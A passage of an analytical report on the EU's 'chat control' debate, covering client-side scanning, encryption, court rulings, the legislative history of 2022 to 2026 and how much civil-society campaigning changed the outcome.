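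Supporters argue that people already accept such checks. The IWF mentions antivirus software, WhatsApp's warnings about suspicious links, and link previews, for which the phone fetches a web page's title and picture before it encrypts the message. When Anna Kassautzki of the SPD asked about virus scanners at the hearing, Eickstädt answered that a virus scanner acts in the user's interest and lets the user decide what happens to anything it finds. She said that Signal does not have to scan the conversation to show link previews, because the link already contains the data needed to load them, and that Signal fetches the preview through an intermediary to keep the user anonymous.

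Her answer on virus scanners is the better one. The IWF is right that some inspection takes place before encryption, since a messenger has to notice that a message contains a link. But people who send a virus by accident are glad when the phone stops them, while people who send abuse images on purpose will try to remove the scanner. A compulsory scanner therefore has to resist the phone's owner. This is hard in an open-source messenger, where users could remove the scanner as easily as an age check. The service would then have to refuse messages from altered apps.

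### Designs that limit the scanner

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) presents two protocols from Google that let a phone check whether a file or link is on someone else's list of harmful items. The protocols build on private set intersection and are meant to make the list auditable. An audit could reveal secret changes to the list, which would answer one objection to Apple's plan, but it would not prevent a government from changing the list openly.

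Child Safety in Europe suggests independent checks of the database and, as another option, scanning only on "verified child accounts or devices". A scanner that warns a child about a suspicious message is much closer to the virus scanner in Eickstädt's comparison. The paper acknowledges that this would not stop adults from exchanging CSAM among themselves. Verifying which accounts belong to children would also bring back the age checks that the club rejects.

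Another approach searches the encrypted messages on the server instead of scanning them on the phone. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) describes such techniques as early-stage and often impractical, but Ghosh and Maniatakos (2026), in *SEEK*, have built a prototype that searches a week of messages in 1.92 seconds. The sender's phone cuts each message into overlapping fragments and encrypts them. An authorised investigator submits an encrypted keyword and carries out a joint calculation with the provider. The investigator learns only whether the keyword occurs, and the provider doesn't learn the messages, the keyword or the result.

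SEEK finds literal words, so it cannot recognise images or judge whether a conversation is grooming, and offenders can defeat it with code words or by encrypting their text beforehand. Its designers intend it for targeted investigations. However, because SEEK hides the keyword from the provider, the provider cannot object if an investigator searches for the name of an opposition politician.

### How much encryption hides from the police

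In Hartmann's experience, encryption seriously obstructs only a clear minority of abuse investigations. He told the committee that most offenders communicate without it. When two suspects do use it, investigators only need to identify one of them by other means and find the messages on that person's devices. He expected a scanning duty to drive technically skilled offenders to other tools, while many others would not know how to switch. He therefore thought server-side hash matching and stronger investigative capacity would be enough.

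His evidence is incomplete because he only sees cases that somebody has discovered, and many of those begin with tips from companies that scan unencrypted services. Abuse in encrypted chats produces fewer tips, so he is less likely to see it. He also testified before Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023. The IWF says that reports of CSAM then fell by 6.9 million, or about 40%, in a year. Many of the lost reports may have been useless to the police, but some would have led to suspects. The IWF also cites a Protect Children Finland survey of over 30,000 offenders, in which 37% said they had first contacted children through encrypted messaging apps. But the IWF's upload prevention would not stop those contacts, because it only recognises known images.

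### The court in Strasbourg and the threat to leave

In *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights considered an order from Russia's security service requiring the messenger Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. The court found that Telegram could comply only by weakening encryption for all its users, and that such a duty was disproportionate and violated the right to private life. Opponents of client-side scanning can make the same objection to a scanner on every phone, which would endanger everyone's messages in order to reach a few suspects. The judgment does not settle the argument about client-side scanning, however, because scanning requires no decryption.

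The club has not softened its position. Writing for the club on 3 October 2025, before an expected Council vote, khaleesi (2025) argues in *German government must reject chat control* that scanning can never be minimally invasive, because the scanner has to act against the user's will. khaleesi adds that this requires backdoors "in the protocols or on the devices". Scanning on the device does not require changing the encryption protocol, so the club's argument depends on the claim about backdoors on devices.

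Signal's *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance* (2025), published the same day, warns that hackers and hostile states could "piggyback on the access granted to the scanning system" instead of breaking Signal's encryption. It adds that a backdoor in one part of a network gives access to every other part. A message from someone outside the EU to a friend in Berlin could be scanned on the friend's phone. Meredith Whittaker, the Signal Foundation's president, wrote that Signal would leave the market rather than build in a scanner. It may not have to choose, since negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content by late November 2026, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net.

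## Who would be scanned and who would see the matches

If a scanner mistakenly flagged a parent's holiday photo of their children on a beach, a moderator at the messaging company would probably look at it first under the Commission's 2022 draft. The draft requires human intervention only where necessary, especially for possible errors and grooming, so a company could forward an apparent copy of a known image without anyone opening it.

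If the moderator thinks the picture may be illegal, the company must send the EU Centre a report with the picture, whatever it knows about Anna's identity, and data on her location such as her IP address. The Centre's staff may discard the report only if it is "manifestly unfounded". A doubtful report goes to Europol and to the police of the country that probably has jurisdiction. The company would tell Anna about the report, but usually only after the Centre has rejected it or three months have passed. The police can ask for a longer delay.

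The reason for passing on doubtful reports is that the Centre's staff know nothing about Anna's family, and a stricter filter would make them discard some reports that the police could have used. But it means a picture of children on a beach could reach four organisations before anyone asks Anna about it.

### The objection to searching everyone

The club would object even if no innocent picture ever got that far, because the software searches the messages of people nobody suspects of anything. khaleesi calls this "the most serious infringement of fundamental rights imaginable" and considers it worse than data retention, in which telephone and internet companies store records of everybody's communications. The quoted claim is exaggerated, but the comparison with data retention has a legal basis, which Felix Reda set out for the Bundestag committee.

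In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive, which had made companies record who contacted whom, when and from where. The court held that the directive went too far, but did not find that it violated the essence of the right to private life, because the records did not reveal what people had said or written. Reda inferred that scanning does violate the essence, because it examines what people say and write. EU law lets legislators limit a right for a good enough reason but never take away its essence, so if Reda is right, scanning would be unlawful however many children it might protect.

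The inference is strong but not conclusive. The court did not have to rule on a program that examines every message but shows people only the matches, and supporters can argue that nobody learns anything about the other messages. EU legislators now rely on a similar distinction. Under the interim rules of July 2026, software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". A language model that recognises grooming from the context of a conversation seems unlikely to meet that condition, and the supporters' defence becomes weaker as detectors improve.

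The club and its allies also expect people to censor themselves. Heise online's *German Yes to chat control?* describes a joint warning with the club in which the digital policy association D64 feared for whistleblowers and journalists' sources. Self-censorship is plausible for someone deciding whether to contact a reporter, but less so for someone sending holiday photos. Companies have scanned unencrypted messages for years without causing any obvious self-censorship, although many users may not know about the scanning.

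Some opponents of chat control did not want all scanning to stop. Türk's Kinderschutzbund rejected searches without suspicion but wanted the EU to extend the interim regulation. Strictly speaking, these positions conflict, because companies that use the interim regulation also search everybody. The extension is easier to defend as a stopgap, because police already work with reports from these scans and would lose some leads if the scans ended before anything replaced them.

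The club makes no such exception. Eickstädt's point that unencrypted messages can also be confidential was a side issue in 2023, when most of the argument concerned encryption, but it had become the main issue by 2026.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The EU institutions changed their answer to the question of whom to scan several times:

| Text | Whose messages the software would search | Compulsory for providers? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
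|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Everyone's on a service under a detection order; for grooming, only conversations with a child | Yes | Included |
| Parliament, November 2023 | Those of users or groups under reasonable suspicion | Yes, after a court order | Excluded |
| Belgian proposal, June 2024 | Those of users who consent; the others cannot send images or videos | Yes | Included, with scanning before encryption |
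| Danish draft, autumn 2025 | Everyone's on a service under an order | Yes | Included, with scanning before encryption |
| Council, November 2025 | Everyone's on services that choose to scan | No | No duty to scan them |
| New interim regulation, July 2026 | Everyone's on services that choose to scan | No | Excluded |

Parliament acted first, when its Civil Liberties Committee adopted the targeted approach by 51 votes to 2, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The plenary made it the negotiating mandate on 22 November 2023, as Pingen reports in *EP Ready to Discuss Proposal to Combat Child Sexual Abuse Online*. Under the mandate, a court could order a search only as a last resort and for a limited time. The mandate met the club's objections to suspicionless searches and to scanning encrypted chats.

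In the IWF's *Dismay as European Parliament votes to limit scope of child sexual abuse* (2023), the charity and more than 65 children's rights organisations complained that the committee's text would end voluntary scanning and leave out grooming. Their complaint had some merit, because a court needs a reason to suspect someone, and at present a scan often provides it. Parliament's approach would help police investigate existing suspects but lead them to fewer new ones.

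In the Council, the Belgian presidency tried to make scanning more acceptable by asking users for their consent. Users who refused could still send text, but not pictures. Such consent would mean little, because a messenger without pictures is of little use to most families, and people would agree to scanning to keep that function. The proposal also did not address the club's objection to scanners on phones. Belgium took it off the agenda in June 2024 when it could not find a majority. In early 2025, Poland proposed leaving scanning voluntary, but did not find a majority either.

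Denmark's draft returned to mandatory scanning. It covered known and unknown images as well as links, and the Council was due to vote on it on 14 October 2025. On 3 October, khaleesi described it under the heading "Old wine in new bottles" and complained that no German ministry would disclose the government's position. The club reminded the government that its coalition agreement promised to protect the confidentiality of private communications. Eickstädt warned that such a law would take away people's privacy and expose secure communications to widespread attacks.

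Germany's vote mattered because at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population between them can block a law in the Council, and Germany alone has almost a fifth. Within days of the club's appeal, the German government ruled out suspicionless chat control. Denmark then abandoned compulsory scanning, as Pingen recounts, and steered the other governments towards a voluntary scheme.

The position the Council agreed in November 2025 kept the risk assessments, the orders to remove material and the EU Centre, but deliberately left out detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* points out that the Council no longer wanted any compulsory scanning, while Parliament, the supposed champion of fundamental rights, wanted it for suspects. The Council's scheme would still lead to searches of far more people than Parliament's.

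### The rules lapse and return

Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began on 9 December 2025, with the interim regulation due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two years. On 11 March, MEPs voted by 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, until August 2027, according to a European Parliament press release. They also wanted a narrower scope, but could not reach an agreement with the Council. On 26 March they rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the regulation lapsed.

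Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat kept scanning private messages after the special exception they had needed to do so expired. On 4 April, they announced that they would continue and blamed the EU for the legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

At the end of June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, got the Council to send its text back for a second reading, in which opponents need an absolute majority of all MEPs, then 360 votes, to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 MEPs voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejection, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The rejection failed because it was 46 votes short of the majority it needed.

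*Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch* (Rudl, 2026) quotes Eickstädt calling the result a severe setback in the fight against suspicionless mass surveillance. Konstantin Macher of the association Digitale Gesellschaft called it a lousy procedural trick. Requiring an absolute majority is normal in EU lawmaking, but it helps supporters of the Council's text because an absent MEP has the same effect as one who votes for it. Amendments that would have exempted unknown material or restricted scanning to suspects also narrowly missed 360 votes.

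MEPs did pass one important change. The new regulation does not apply to communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" exclude client-side scanning, in which a phone checks a photo before encrypting it. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026), France called the wording very broad and expressed deep concern, but it approved the text on 23 July so that reporting could resume.

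EDRi's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* says the new exception applies from 31 July 2026. On 6 August, Rath (2026), in *Streit um Chatkontrolle*, still described legalisation as upcoming. By either account, companies had scanned for almost four months without an exception. Rath reports that Reda's organisation, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, had filed a lawsuit against Meta's scanning in Passau three years earlier. According to Rath, the case had reached the higher regional court in Munich and might succeed. The new regulation only lifts the ePrivacy Directive's ban. Meta and other companies still need a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and the legislators wrote in the text that they were not providing one.

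Under the current rules, which apply until 3 April 2028, providers may scan unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, but no EU law compels them to. A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it, but the company can report a match with a known image without this check. Reports go to the police or to organisations such as NCMEC, because the EU Centre does not exist yet. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan.

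Companies must also publish their error rates every year, and member states must report how many children they identified and how many offenders courts convicted. If they report properly, the Commission will have some of the data it lacked in 2025.

### Talks without a deal

The permanent law remains unfinished. By June 2026 the negotiators had compromised in almost every area except the scanning of private communications, according to heise online's *Partial victory with a catch*. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) sums up the dispute as whether companies should be allowed to scan all users or be obliged to scan suspects. The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, did not resolve it, Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

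*Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises a note in which the Irish presidency of the Council said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against particular users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as search plans and later reviews, as long as these did not obstruct or delay the scanning.

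A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that the governments disagreed widely about what voluntary searches should cover. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, at least nine wanted to include known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Others would have settled for images, or for known images only. Spain's representative mentioned that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find the videos, the videos were presumably not in private chats, and TikTok could remove them without scanning anyone's messages.

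Parliament's negotiators insist that searches target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, as saying that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The cable describes an Irish plan to bypass these negotiators by bringing in the leaders of Parliament's political groups. The presidency denies contacting those leaders.

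Permanent voluntary scanning is also harder to justify than a temporary exception. In a recital to the July regulation, the EU's legislators acknowledge that permanent "general and indiscriminate monitoring" of all users' communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Such interference is lawful only if it is justified. The German bar association (DAV), which Reuter quotes, adds that making mass surveillance voluntary for providers does not make it compatible with the rule of law. Users can avoid the scanning only by leaving the service.

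On 1 December, the French news outlet Contexte published a leaked Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, although negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. The DAV warned that the change could permit client-side scanning. Nobody could force Signal to install a scanner, which was the danger in 2022, but a company that wanted one on its users' phones would no longer face an explicit prohibition. The leaked plan also combined voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Macher called that ridiculous, saying that doing both is no compromise if the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

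On 1 December, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists against the plans. The member states' ambassadors met the next day. As of 5 December 2026, there is no deal, and the next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If that session fails too, the interim regulation continues.

### How much the campaign changed

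The events of October 2025 look like a success for the campaign. On 3 October, while the German government was still silent, the club and Signal both publicly appealed to it. The alliance "Chatkontrolle stoppen" ("Stop Chat Control"), to which the club belongs, had published instructions for contacting ministries and members of the Bundestag. The government declared its opposition within days, and Denmark gave up compulsory scanning the same autumn. The public pressure may well have mattered, at least to the timing.

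But Germany might have refused anyway. The previous government had opposed the plans, the coalition agreement pointed the same way, and the Council had failed to agree on compulsory scanning under Belgium's presidency, well before that week in October. Nor can anyone separate the club's influence from that of its allies, who made much the same demands at the same time. Signal could also threaten to leave the market, and the Global Encryption Coalition says in its *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025) that its more than 500 members had pushed back too. An official's account of whose argument changed the government's mind would be better evidence than these dates.

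The campaign has had less success against voluntary scanning. The same groups opposed it in July 2026 and lost. Reuter describes an open letter of 1 December in which the alliance complained that Germany's interior ministry was, in the negotiations, supporting voluntary scanning of people under no suspicion. The letter asked the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to make sure the government voted against it. One reason the campaign has had less success here may be that messaging companies and security experts sided with the club on encryption, whereas Google, Meta and Microsoft want to keep scanning unencrypted messages.
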